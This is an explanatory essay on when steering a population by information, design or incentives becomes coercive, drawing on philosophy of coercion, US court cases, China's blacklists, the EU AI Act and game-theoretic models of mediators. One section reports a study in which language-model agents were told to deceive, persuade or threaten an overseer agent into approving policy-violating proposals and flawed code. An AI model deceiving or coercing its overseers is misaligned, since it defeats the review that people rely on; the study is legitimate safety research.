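# Steering a population without coercing it: how to tell the difference when an AI system does the steering

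## What it means to steer a population, and the three ways an AI system can do it

Steering a population means deliberately shifting the behaviour or beliefs of many people toward a chosen goal, by whatever means. Governments do it when they tax tobacco, print warnings on the packet or fine people for smoking indoors. Companies do it when they lay out a shop or website so that customers spend more. Software now does much of this steering. People find much of what they read, buy and apply for through search engines, recommender systems (the programs that pick what someone sees next on a social network or video site) and assistants that run on large language models. Whoever runs such a system can adjust it for millions of users in an afternoon. Philosophers have long asked, mostly about the state and its laws, which ways of steering people are coercive, which are wrong for some other reason,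 and who has the right to use them.

Steering is close to what scholars of law and public policy call regulation. *What is regulation?* (Koop, 2015), a survey of the most-cited articles in six social sciences, quotes the legal scholar Julia Black's prominent definition of regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" with some intended outcome. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021), which covers regulation by software, also emphasises sustained and intentional attempts, and distinguishes them from social order that emerges without anyone planning it. In this report, steering must also be intentional, but it covers beliefs as well as behaviour.

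The intention matters because these systems have large effects that nobody intended. A video site that tunes its recommendations to keep people watching is steering them toward watching. If outrage keeps people watching, and users grow angrier, the anger is a side effect. It may be worse than anything the company intended, and the company may well be to blame for it, but nobody has steered the population toward anger.

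### Coercion, authority, legitimacy, convergence

Coercion is getting people to comply by threats or force that leave them no reasonable alternative, though accounts differ on the exact conditions. People also use the word more loosely for peer pressure, advertising and even upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* deliberately sets aside such things as mere disapproval and wheedling. It also reports that few philosophers think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to do without some of it. So to call a policy coercive is to say that it needs a justification, which it may or may not have. We can tell whether a policy is coercive by looking at what happens to people who refuse.

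Authority is a right to issue directives that those addressed have a duty or reason to follow. The question here is where the body giving the directive gets that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) distinguishes this from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because enough of them believe, perhaps falsely, that it has the right.

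An organisation can make a decision it has no authority to make without coercing anyone. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). On most phones, contact-tracing apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but prevented health services from combining it with their own manual tracing. They threatened nobody and may even have struck the right balance, but Lazar argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that decision.

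Legitimacy is the moral justification of a body's power over those subject to it. Many political philosophers, though not Lazar, use "legitimacy" for what the last two paragraphs call authority. The two overlap, but a body can have legitimacy without authority. A tram company, for instance, may be fully justified in setting its timetable without anyone thereby owing it a duty to ride. Social scientists often use the word in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it, which an opinion poll could in principle measure. This is public acceptance, and it is an especially poor test of whether steering is justified, because a steering body can produce it. For example, an assistant that shapes what a million people read about the council can also raise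 the council's approval.

Finally, the term "convergence" only describes a population coming to act or think alike. Counting can establish that this has happened, but not whether anyone steered or coerced the population, or whether anyone had the right to.

### Prospects, options and attitudes

All bodies that steer a population have power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) defines power, roughly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects (how well or badly their lives go), options (what they can choose to do) and attitudes (their beliefs and desires).

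Lazar illustrates the three ways elsewhere with Alice and Bob, who work for rival firms. Alice wants Bob's corporate secrets. If she breaks his arm, she changes his prospects. If she hacks his computer so that it uploads his emails to her server, she changes his options, because he can no longer keep the secrets. If she shows him good evidence that publishing them would benefit society, she changes his beliefs and perhaps his desires. Lazar counts all three as power, even the last, in which Alice tells Bob only the truth.

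AI systems already do all three. An automated score that helps decide a loan, a visa or a welfare payment changes people's prospects. Meta changed users' options when it put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world Horizons, which made it impossible to grope another user's avatar. Search rankings and chatbot summaries change attitudes. Lazar distinguishes a tool of power, such as the law or an algorithm, from the way someone uses it, and holds that any tool can in principle be used in any of the three ways. An assistant that people consult about everything can be used in all three during a single conversation.

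The definition yields a simple sorting of the means of steering:

- Incentives change prospects: a payment or a penalty alters what a person stands to gain or lose by a choice.
- Design changes options: someone adds a possibility, removes it, or moves it to the bottom of the menu.
- Information changes attitudes.

Lazar defines the first of these, options, more broadly. He counts a penalty or reward attached to a choice as a change to the person's options. As soon as Alice threatens to have Bob's arm broken if he stays silent, Bob has lost the option of staying silent and unhurt. That description is reasonable, but it groups a bus voucher, a threat and a locked door together, and the question of coercion is largely about how those three differ. For this purpose, it seems better to use "options" for what a person is able to do at all and "prospects" for the good or bad consequences a choice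 will have for them. Even then, knowing which category an influence belongs to doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable, since a bonus and a fine both change prospects, and a true warning and a lie both change attitudes.

Lazar also proposes ways of measuring how much power someone has: its degree (how strong and reliable the effect on a person is), its scope (how much of the person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are under the same hand). The last explains why an influence too weak for any individual to notice can still matter. He imagines an evenly divided electorate in which somebody can nudge each voter by a fraction of a per cent. Put numbers on it: a million voters, each as likely to vote one way as the other, each deciding independently. Chance alone then produces a winning margin on the order of 1,000 votes. Shift every voter's probability by a fifth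 of a percentage point, from 50 to 50.2 per cent, and the expected result is 502,000 to 498,000, a margin of 4,000, or four standard deviations. The favoured side wins almost every time. No voter could honestly report having felt anything. (Real voters are neither independent nor evenly balanced, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

### Acting alike and thinking alike

On 16 October 1955, Sweden held a referendum on whether to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. About 83 per cent of voters wanted to stay on the left. The vote was not binding, and parliament approved the change in 1963. The whole country switched sides at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. The government had prepared for the switch with a four-year education programme and a logo that appeared on milk cartons and underwear.

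Drivers' behavior converged almost completely, though their opinions didn't have to. A driver who had voted against the change could still think it was a stupid idea while carefully keeping to the right. The risk of a fatal crash, far more than the law, kept such a driver on the right once everyone else was driving there.

States usually require only that people follow their directives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state is rightly satisfied with this, whatever people's motives. The same entry distinguishes authority over action from authority over belief. A traffic regulation gives drivers a reason to do something, while a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. An institution may well have the first kind of authority without the second. For example, few people who accept that a council may set a speed limit would accept that it may also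 tell them what to think of the limit.

Incentives and design act on conduct first, and can leave belief unchanged. Someone whom the council pays to take the tram may still loathe it. Information changes conduct, if at all, by changing belief first. Pressure on the expression of belief gives the most misleading results, because what people say is itself conduct. John Stuart Mill wrote that the social intolerance of his day "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them", a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its history of coercion. Someone who surveyed Mill's neighbours would have mistaken their caution about what to say for shared belief.

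### Four cases

How a population reached its present state is a separate question from whether its members now resemble each other. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | Without coercion | By coercion |
|---|---|---|
| **People come out alike** | Free agreement | Forced agreement |
| **People come out different** | Tolerated disagreement | Forced division |

A scientific consensus is the standard example of free agreement. Chemists agree on what water consists of because the experiments keep giving the same result, and a student who doubts it can repeat them. Scientists also face pressure over grants and jobs, so real agreement is seldom entirely free. A state gets forced agreement when it bars from public office everyone who will not profess the official religion. If the same state lets its citizens worship as they like and penalizes none of their choices, it will probably get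 tolerated disagreement.

Forced division is easier to overlook. Laws that segregate people by race are an ugly example, since they keep apart groups that might otherwise have mixed. Competition law is another example. Courts fine firms that agree on a price to keep the firms' conduct from converging, and most people who have thought about these fines approve of them.

The answer can differ for conduct and for belief, so the table needs to be filled in once for each. In the autumn of 1967, Swedish drivers all kept to the right because a law required it, though oncoming traffic also gave them a reason to do so. They still differed freely about whether the law was a good one.

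So how uniformly a population behaves does not show whether it was coerced, since each row of the table contains both a coerced case and an uncoerced one. Suppose a city lets cars with odd number plates drive on Mondays and cars with even plates on Tuesdays, and fines anyone who drives on the wrong day. On either morning, half the drivers will be on the road. They will seem to have made up their own minds, but the fine explains nearly all of the difference between those who drive and those who don't.

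Uniformity can still be a clue to coercion, especially when people would have differed widely if left alone. Most observers would suspect coercion if a million people gave identical answers about abortion or the best football club, but not if they all agreed on the boiling point of water.

### A city with one assistant

An invented city can illustrate all these distinctions. Its million residents book travel, apply for permits and claim benefits through a single AI assistant that the council runs. A peak-hour car trip into the centre needs a reserved road slot, which the assistant books just as it books a tram seat. Residents make 200,000 such trips on an ordinary weekday morning. The air is polluted and buses get stuck in traffic, so the council wants to cut the number of trips by a fifth, to 160,000.

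There are at least five ways to get there.

1. **Information.** When a resident asks for a car slot, the assistant shows how long the trip is likely to take, what it will cost, and how the tram or a later start would compare. Then it books whatever the resident picks.
2. **Payment.** Regular peak-hour drivers earn a credit for each morning on which they travel some other way or at some other time.
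3. **A changed default.** Asked simply to "get me to work", the assistant books the tram. One tap changes the booking to the car, at the same price as before.
4. **Refusal to book the trip.** Once the assistant has booked 160,000 car slots for a morning, it offers no more. No rule forbids the next resident to drive and no fine follows. There is just no slot to be had.
5. **Loss of benefits.** Residents who go on driving at peak hours lose part of the housing or child benefit that they claim through the same assistant.

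In Lazar's terms, the first measure works on attitudes. The changed default and the refusal both work on options through design, though the default leaves every option in place. The payment and the loss of benefits both work on prospects, so they fall in the same category even though residents would probably be quickest to tell these two apart.

None of the five requires everyone to act alike, since the council would be content if four-fifths of the trips went on as before. Any of them, at the right strength, could bring the total down to 160,000. A sensor on the ring road would record the same number in each case, but not whether the missing drivers had changed their minds, taken the money, failed to notice the default, found no slot, or needed the child benefit.

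## Threats, offers and penalties: when an incentive becomes coercive

Most philosophers who have tried to explain how threatening people with a loss differs from offering them a reward start from "Coercion", an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He asked what has to be true for one party, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A. Slightly simplified, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions are:

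1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

In the invented city, P is the council and A is driving into the centre at peak hours. The council announces that drivers will lose part of their child benefit. A resident who believes this, and leaves her car at home partly to keep the money, meets all six conditions. Her neighbour sold his car last year for unrelated reasons, so he fails the sixth. A third resident keeps driving and loses the money. He fails the fifth condition, so on Nozick's account the council still has not coerced him.

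That last result makes Nozick's account awkward for judging a policy. If 40,000 drivers give way and 160,000 accept the loss, then on his account at most 40,000 were coerced, even though the council aimed the measure at all 200,000. Some philosophers avoid this problem by keeping "coercion" for attempts that succeed and calling the attempt itself "coercive", which seems sensible here. Nozick also left out direct force, so a locked door or a booking system with no slots left does not coerce anyone in his sense, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

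### Comparing refusal with the baseline

The third condition is too broad. The travel credit also makes driving less desirable than not driving, because a driver forgoes the credit. Any offer has the same logical form as a threat, since in both cases P will do something if and only if Q does something. For example, a robber or a company selling the only cure for a disease could say "Your money or your life."

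What separates them is a comparison with the baseline, the situation Q would be in, or ought to be in, without the proposal. Write *b* for how well off Q is at the baseline, and *r* for how well off Q is after refusing, once P has done what P said. Then the proposal is

- a threat if *r* < *b*
- an offer if *r* ≥ *b*.

Suppose driving is worth €40 a month more to a resident than taking the tram. We count how well off she was before the council did anything as zero, and *c* is how well off she is if she complies. The council might propose any of the three things below, with all amounts in euros a month.

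| Proposal | Complies (*c*) | Refuses (*r*) | *c* − *r* | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit of 60 for leaving the car at home | 60 − 40 = 20 | 0 | 20 | Offer |
| 60 off her child benefit if she drives | −40 | −60 | 20 | Threat |
| A credit of 50 if she doesn't drive, 10 off her benefit if she does | 50 − 40 = 10 | −10 | 20 | Throffer |

All three give her the same €20 reason to give up the car, so a council that cared only about the traffic count could treat them as interchangeable. She would not, because complying leaves her €20 better off than before under the credit and €40 worse off under the threat to her benefit. Philosophers call a proposal that both rewards compliance and punishes refusal a "throffer". Since *r* is below *b*, the test classes throffers as threats.

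Some threats are too minor to coerce. Most people would find a €10 deduction annoying and drive anyway. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, therefore requires that complying leave Q considerably better off than refusing, which in the notation above means that *c* − *r* must reach some threshold. He doesn't claim to know where the threshold lies, and he is unsure whether someone who hands over $199 to stop a stranger throwing ink on a $200 blazer has been coerced. Because *c* and *r* measure well-being, for which euros are only a proxy, the same €60 deduction might coerce a parent who is behind on the rent but barely matter to a surgeon.

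### Which baseline?

Most of the philosophical dispute is about what *b* is, since the arithmetic is trivial once we know it. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and he knew that these can differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some task. If *b* is what usually happens, the proposal is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets only the beating he would have got anyway. If *b* is what ought to happen, it is plainly a threat, because the slave should not be beaten at all.

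Nozick's solution was that when the two baselines diverge, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not being beaten, so he faces a threat. The rule also covers a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands an unpleasant favour as well. Morally the dealer ought to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this too is a threat. But it is hard to explain why preferences should decide the baseline only when the two diverge, and letting them always decide it has worse results. Most of us would prefer free electricity, and on that baseline a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them.

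Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is still the usual starting point, chose the moral baseline. His test has two parts. P must propose to make Q worse off than Q ought to be, which often means violating Q's rights, and Q must have no reasonable choice but to comply. What counts as reasonable depends on what P demands. The threat of a beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not do the same if the demand were to commit murder. In the city, the first part depends on what child benefit is for. If the law grants it to every parent, a resident ought to have it however she gets to work, and docking it makes her worse off than she ought to be. Whether she has a reasonable alternative depends on her rent, her wages and the tram.

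The moral baseline oddly implies that ordinary law enforcement may not be coercive. A driver who blocks a fire hydrant deserves a fine, so the threat of one does not put her below where she ought to be. The legal philosopher William Edmundson concluded that on a moralised account, a state that justly threatens to punish people isn't coercing them at all. Wertheimer and others reply that a threat of jail can be wrong on its face and still justified on balance. Even so, the account is inconvenient for anyone who uses "coercive" to pick out the policies that need justifying, because they would have to know what the council is entitled to do before they could tell whether it had anything to justify. Zimmerman similarly complains that if coercion depended on prior rights and wrongs, people arguing over whether capitalist employers coerce their workers would have to settle those first, and then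 nobody would care about the coercion.

Zimmerman proposes a baseline that needs no moral judgment. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man and leaves him on the beach of the island where the factory stands. The next day the owner offers him a job that is much worse than any on the mainland, and the man will starve if he refuses. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same proposal. Both proposals are offers when compared with starving on the beach, and both owners exploit the man. Zimmerman argues that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is actively preventing him from being somewhere he would much prefer and could feasibly reach. The same reasoning distinguishes a dealer who corners the market in penicillin from one who happens to own the last supply after an accident destroys the rest.

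One could reply that the kidnapping coerces and the job offer only takes advantage of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this disagreement may be more verbal than substantive, and that seems right. Whichever label we choose, we have to find out how people ended up in a position where the offer looked good. For example, a council would be in the kidnapper's position if it abolished child benefit in the spring and brought it back in the autumn as a reward for taking the tram.

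Joel Feinberg's case of the lecherous millionaire is difficult for all of these tests. A child is gravely ill, and the millionaire will pay for surgery if the child's mother becomes his mistress. If she refuses, the child is as ill as before, so the proposal looks like an offer. The moral baseline gives the same answer unless he already owes her the money, and he did nothing to cause the illness. Feinberg still counts the proposal as coercive because he looks at the pressure on her will rather than at a baseline. The drawback is that any sufficiently tempting offer can then coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back if the person dreads it enough.

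It seems better to say that the millionaire exploits the mother without coercing her, and that exploitation can be just as bad. The travel credit could raise the same worry if it were €500 a month, because a family behind on the rent might be unable to turn it down. The council should then worry that it is clearing the roads mainly of poor people's cars, even though it still would not have threatened anyone.

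### The power behind the threat

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that this debate focuses on the wrong party, because it examines how a proposal affects the person who receives it and hardly asks how the other person came to be able to make it. Suppose Smith threatens to smash Jones's car unless Jones pays him $50. For Nozick, the threat is credible if Jones believes that paying makes the smashing less likely. Anderson asks why Jones can't put the car in a garage, hit back, or call the police, and what Smith would lose by carrying out the threat. If Jones could easily and safely protect his car and pays anyway, we may reasonably deny that Smith coerced him.

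On Anderson's account, coercion is the use of a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do, usually across a broad range of activities. The powerful party can use force or threaten it, though a state or a mafia with a fearsome reputation may rarely need to carry out its threats. Because force counts, prison is a central case of coercion, whereas Nozick's conditions leave it out. The law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. The account also doesn't depend on who is in the right, so someone who justifiably holds off an attacker at gunpoint may still be coercing him.

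Withholding goods can also give someone this kind of power. Anderson mentions monopolies over food, water, housing, medical care and employment. He singles out exclusion from banking and credit as a relatively new form, which is more dangerous when a few institutions control access and act together. Where there are many suppliers, one supplier's refusal to deal is mostly an inconvenience. Judged by how much it restricts what a household can do, docking €60 from one with two good salaries would hardly count as coercion. Cutting the same household off from the only assistant through which it can book travel, get permits and claim benefits probably would, especially if it could not switch to another system.

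The account has trouble with threats against third parties. Anderson is surely right that the owners of a rabbit named Toby coerced nobody when they announced online that they would cook him unless people paid $50,000. But he bases this on the fact that the people who paid had no obligation to save Toby. The same reasoning implies that kidnappers coerce a mother who pays a ransom, since she has a duty to protect her child, but not a friend who pays the same ransom purely out of affection, and few people would accept that.

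Still, Anderson's questions are easier to answer when judging a government or a company. An observer can find out who controls a benefit, how much people depend on it and whether anyone else supplies it, without working out why each resident left the car at home.

### When a benefit acquires a condition

A body that wants to steer people can often attach a condition to something they already receive instead of inventing a new penalty. Zimmerman discusses a donor who has given money to a college for years and now says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and we may suppose that admitting more women is just. Zimmerman still calls this a coercive threat, because the college would lose what it had come to expect. On Wertheimer's account, it is a threat only if the college had some claim to the money. Feinberg would look at how much pressure the college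 is under. On Anderson's approach, it matters whether the college could survive without the donor or find another one.

The accounts disagree less about child benefit. Parents expect to receive it, and they ought to receive it if the law grants it to all of them, so a new travel condition is a threat on either baseline. Whether the threat coerces them then depends on how much they rely on the money.

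The travel credit is trickier because it began as an offer. It does not become a threat just because it has existed for a long time. A resident who has always known that drivers don't get the credit expects not to get it if she drives. But the baseline for the council's next proposal does change over time.

Suppose she has taken the €60 for three years and is used to being €20 a month better off than when she drove. The council now announces that it will pay the credit only to people who also give up evening car trips, which would cost her another €15. If she accepts, she is 60 − 40 − 15 = €5 above where she started. If she refuses, she loses the credit, goes back to driving and is at zero. These terms would have been an offer if the council had proposed them at the start, when her baseline was zero. After three years she expects to be at 20, so refusing would leave her below her baseline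 (*r* < *b*), and the same terms are a threat.

On Wertheimer's account, she needs a claim to the money, not just an expectation of it. She might have a claim if the council promised that the credit would last and she sold her car because of that promise. She would then also be unable to go back to where she started. The difference between a claim and an expectation matters because a council could exploit it by paying generously at first and adding conditions once people had come to depend on the money.

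### Federal money and the American states

The US Supreme Court has decided much the same question about federal grants to the states. In 1984 Congress told the states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5 per cent of their federal highway funds. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court upheld the condition. The money at stake was less than half of one per cent of the state's budget.

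*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states both fund. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to many more people, and a state that refused risked losing its existing Medicaid funding as well as the new money. According to figures published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Medicaid made up over 20 per cent of the average state's budget, and federal funds covered between 50 and 83 per cent of that. At least a tenth of the average state's budget was therefore at stake, about twenty times the share in *South Dakota v. Dole*. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threatened loss "a gun to the head", and the Court held that Congress could not take away existing funds from states that declined the expansion.

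In the passage that the UNC School of Government excerpts, Roberts also relied on the difference between refusing new funds to states that reject the new conditions and threatening the funds they already have. In the notation above, withholding only the new funds would leave a refusing state at *b*, while taking away its existing funds would put it far below *b*.

That can't be the whole difference between the cases, because South Dakota also stood to lose money it was already receiving. Judged against the expected baseline, Congress made a threat both times. The cases differed most in whether a state could reasonably refuse, which is the second part of Wertheimer's test. South Dakota could have kept its beer law and found half a per cent of its budget elsewhere, but few states could replace the tenth at risk in the Medicaid case. The Court did not say where between these figures coercion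 begins, as the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) points out, and few other federal programmes are close to Medicaid in size.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented on this point, in effect disputed the baseline. She argued that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger programme in its place, and that no state would have had a right to the old one. This argument is serious if *b* means what the states were entitled to, but much weaker if *b* means what they had reasonably planned around, as the resident had with her three-year-old credit. Much of the loss would also have fallen on patients, for whom state governments are responsible. The budget shares don't show this, and it makes the case look a little like Anderson's threats against third parties.

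### Blacklists and social scores

China's social credit system is the usual example of a state steering its whole population with rewards and penalties. It doesn't give each citizen a single national score, though many people believe it does. Some cities and companies have run their own points schemes, but the heavier penalties come from separate blacklists that courts and government agencies keep for particular kinds of misconduct.

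The best-known blacklist in China's social credit system is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who can pay a court judgment but refuse to. Until they pay, they can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, among other restrictions. In March 2025 the central leadership issued guidelines on the whole system, directing agencies to keep penalties within the law and in proportion to the misconduct, and to make it easier for people to clear their records.

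Compared with what a debtor could do before, the travel ban is clearly a threat. On Wertheimer's account, we must first decide how badly off a person who won't pay a lawful debt ought to be, and if the ban is a fair penalty, it may not count as a threat. Anderson's account doesn't require this judgment, because a state that can shut someone out of most long-distance travel has the kind of power he describes, whether or not it uses that power fairly. The debtor can at least end the ban by paying. A blacklist with vaguer grounds for entry or no clear way off would be much harder to defend.

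The European Union's AI Act (2024) approaches social scoring from a different angle. Article 5(1)(c), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans them if the resulting score leads to bad treatment of either of two kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
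- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The article can apply without a threat, and even when people don't know about the score in time to change their behaviour. It is aimed at unfair treatment, some of which will also be coercive. Suppose the city's assistant scored residents on their travel habits and used the score to cut their child benefit. That would look like a clear case of the first kind, since child benefit has nothing to do with commuting. A proportionate fine for driving at peak hours would probably escape the ban, although it is just as much a threat. And if the council used a simple rule instead of a score, such as cutting the benefit after ten peak-hour trips, the article probably wouldn't apply, even though the parents would lose the same money.

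### Threats between AI agents

AI systems can also make threats, and they increasingly deal with each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on large language models could influence one another by persuasion, deception or coercion. They define coercion as changing the incentives attached to a target's options "by threatening and imposing costs", so that the target changes its behaviour to avoid or reduce those costs. This is close to Nozick's account, except that it includes costs the agent has already imposed. The definition doesn't include a baseline or address whether the target has a reasonable alternative.

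In the three main settings, one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something that should have been rejected: a proposal that broke a data-protection policy, computer code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. The researchers told the first agent which form of influence to use. For coercion, they also gave it tools to disrupt the overseer's work or increase the risk of harm to a named person. They ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times per form of influence, and compared approval rates with those in runs where the agent was not told to influence the overseer.

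Telling the agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points on average, telling it to persuade raised them by 19, and telling it to coerce raised them by 6. The coercion figure is low partly because some models refused, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 95 per cent of its runs. Among runs in which the agent attempted coercion and followed its other instructions, the increase was 15 points, but that compares a selected group of runs with the baseline. A method that avoids this selection gave 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction. All these figures also include an advantage unrelated to threats, because an agent trying to exert influence could keep going after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision.

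Even the approvals that followed a threat are doubtful cases of coercion. Nozick's sixth condition requires that the threatened party comply partly to avoid the threatened consequence. The overseer did not give the threat as a reason in any of the 943 approvals that followed one. Nearly all of these approvals came in the overseer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98 per cent of its runs. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have won the approvals, or may have given the overseer a face-saving way to back down. The transcripts can't settle the question, because a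 model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted.

Threats had more visible effects when two agents negotiated a meeting time as equals. An agent told to coerce got its preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, against 2.7 per cent without such an instruction. But 44.7 per cent of the negotiations ended with no meeting at all, often because the threatening agent held out when the other offered a compromise. (These runs had a shorter turn limit than the others, so the rate of failure may be somewhat overstated.)

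We can't infer much from this about how people would respond to a threat to their child benefit. An overseer agent had to apply a document in at most four messages. It had no rent to pay and no children, and it's unclear that the threatened disruption made it worse off in any sense that matters for *r* and *b*. The researchers say only that agents have "functional dependencies", such as tools and performance targets, that others can interfere with. They also did not control for the possibility that the models recognised the situation as a test. A parent who needs the €60 has more to lose, and might well give way to a threat that these agents named and disregarded.

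## A mathematical model of steering by payments and advice

Suppose the council had to steer its residents without threats. The assistant could pay and advise them, but could not fine them or take options away. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, worked out how much a steering body can achieve under similar limits.

In the model, a group of players repeats the same game for *T* rounds while a mediator watches. In each round the mediator can attach payments to the players' possible actions, but the payments can never be negative, so it cannot fine anyone. In some versions it can also recommend an action to each player. The mediator wants the players to settle on a particular equilibrium of the game. It succeeds if, as the rounds go by, their play becomes indistinguishable from that equilibrium and the average payment per round shrinks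 to zero. Without the limit on payments the problem would be trivial, since a mediator with unlimited money could pay the players to do anything.

### Equilibrium and regret

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Swedish drivers kept left until September 1967 and kept right afterwards, and both arrangements were equilibria. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be worse than others for everyone.

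Game theorists often assume that players are already in an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players learn from experience, in the following sense. Suppose a commuter takes the car on some mornings and the tram on others. After 100 mornings she works out that taking the tram every day would have saved her 200 minutes. Her regret is 200 minutes, or 2 minutes a morning. In symbols, if *v*ₜ(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned her in round *t*, including any payment from the mediator, and *a*ₜ is what she actually did, then

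Regret(*T*) = max over *a* of Σ *v*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *v*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the other players do. She may still make many mistakes, but she won't keep passing over a clearly better option forever. Standard learning algorithms keep total regret to roughly √*T* after *T* rounds, so after a million rounds it is about 1,000 points, or 0.001 per round.

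### A promise to the stag hunter

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 1 point. A hunter who hunts hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hunt stag too, so learners who start out doubtful tend to settle on hare. In a version that Zhang and colleagues simulated, pairs of learners ended up in the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points.

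Now the mediator promises 0.6 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then earns 1 if the other hunter does the same and 0.6 if not, while hunting hare still earns 0.5, so stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Hunters who see this both hunt stag, so the mediator never has to pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, proved a general result about promises of this kind. Their interested party can't change the rules, forbid anything or collect fines. Its only power is that people believe it will pay what it promises. To make a chosen outcome the only rational one, it must be prepared to pay

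*k* = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from that outcome.

Keeping players at an equilibrium costs the mediator nothing, because nobody can gain by deviating alone. Any other outcome requires payments. Suppose the mediator wanted Ann to hunt stag while Ben hunted hare. Ann could gain 0.5 by switching to hare and Ben could gain 0.5 by switching to stag, so the mediator would have to pay them 1 point in total every round.

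An interested party can decide who gets what by making promises it never has to pay. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half as much. The interested party promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast server, and promises the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does better on the fast server and the second does better on the slow one, so they split up and the interested party pays nothing. Swapping the promises would have given the second user the fast server and the payoff of 6.

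### What it costs to steer people who are still learning

Learners don't work this out in advance, so they will sometimes trigger the promise. Suppose each hunter's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 points. With the promise in place, a hunter loses at least 0.1 points each time he goes for hare, so he can do it at most 10,000 times. The mediator therefore pays the other hunter 0.6 in at most 10,000 rounds, an average of no more than 0.006 per round.

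In other games the target may leave a player exactly indifferent between the intended action and another one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus, α, for playing the intended action. A larger bonus brings learners into line sooner, but the mediator has to keep paying it. If regret is at most √*T*, a player can be off target in at most √*T*/α rounds, which is a fraction 1/(α√*T*) of the total. Leaving out constants, the average payment is then about

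α + 1/(α√*T*),

where the second term is compensation to players whose partners strayed. The sum is smallest when α = *T*^(−1/4). Both the average payment and the share of rounds off target then shrink at the rate *T*^(−1/4). Playing 16 times as many rounds halves them, though the total the mediator pays out still grows.

The total budget has to be able to grow with the number of rounds, even though the mediator's promises cost nothing when players believe them. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed total budget, there are no-regret players who defeat the mediator over a long enough horizon. Suppose the budget is 100 points and the players are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Whenever the mediator promises enough to make that equilibrium unstable, the players can respond with moves that cost the mediator more than half a point. They can do this at most 200 times before the budget runs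 out, and then they return to the bad equilibrium permanently. If they wait 10,000 rounds before starting, their regret stays within an allowance proportional to √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.

The constants matter as well. With two players, payoffs between 0 and 1, and regret of √*T*, the theorem guarantees an average payment below 0.1 only after about 10 million rounds. For commuters, that is some 40,000 years of weekday mornings. Software agents that play a thousand rounds a second would get there in about three hours. (Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the constants small.)

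Steering is harder in games with several moves, such as poker, if the mediator sees only what happened and not what players would have done at turns that never came up. In that case, no fixed cap on individual payments is high enough for every game. Steering is possible again if the cap can rise with *T*, but the average payment shrinks only at the rate *T*^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 100 million rounds instead of 0.01.

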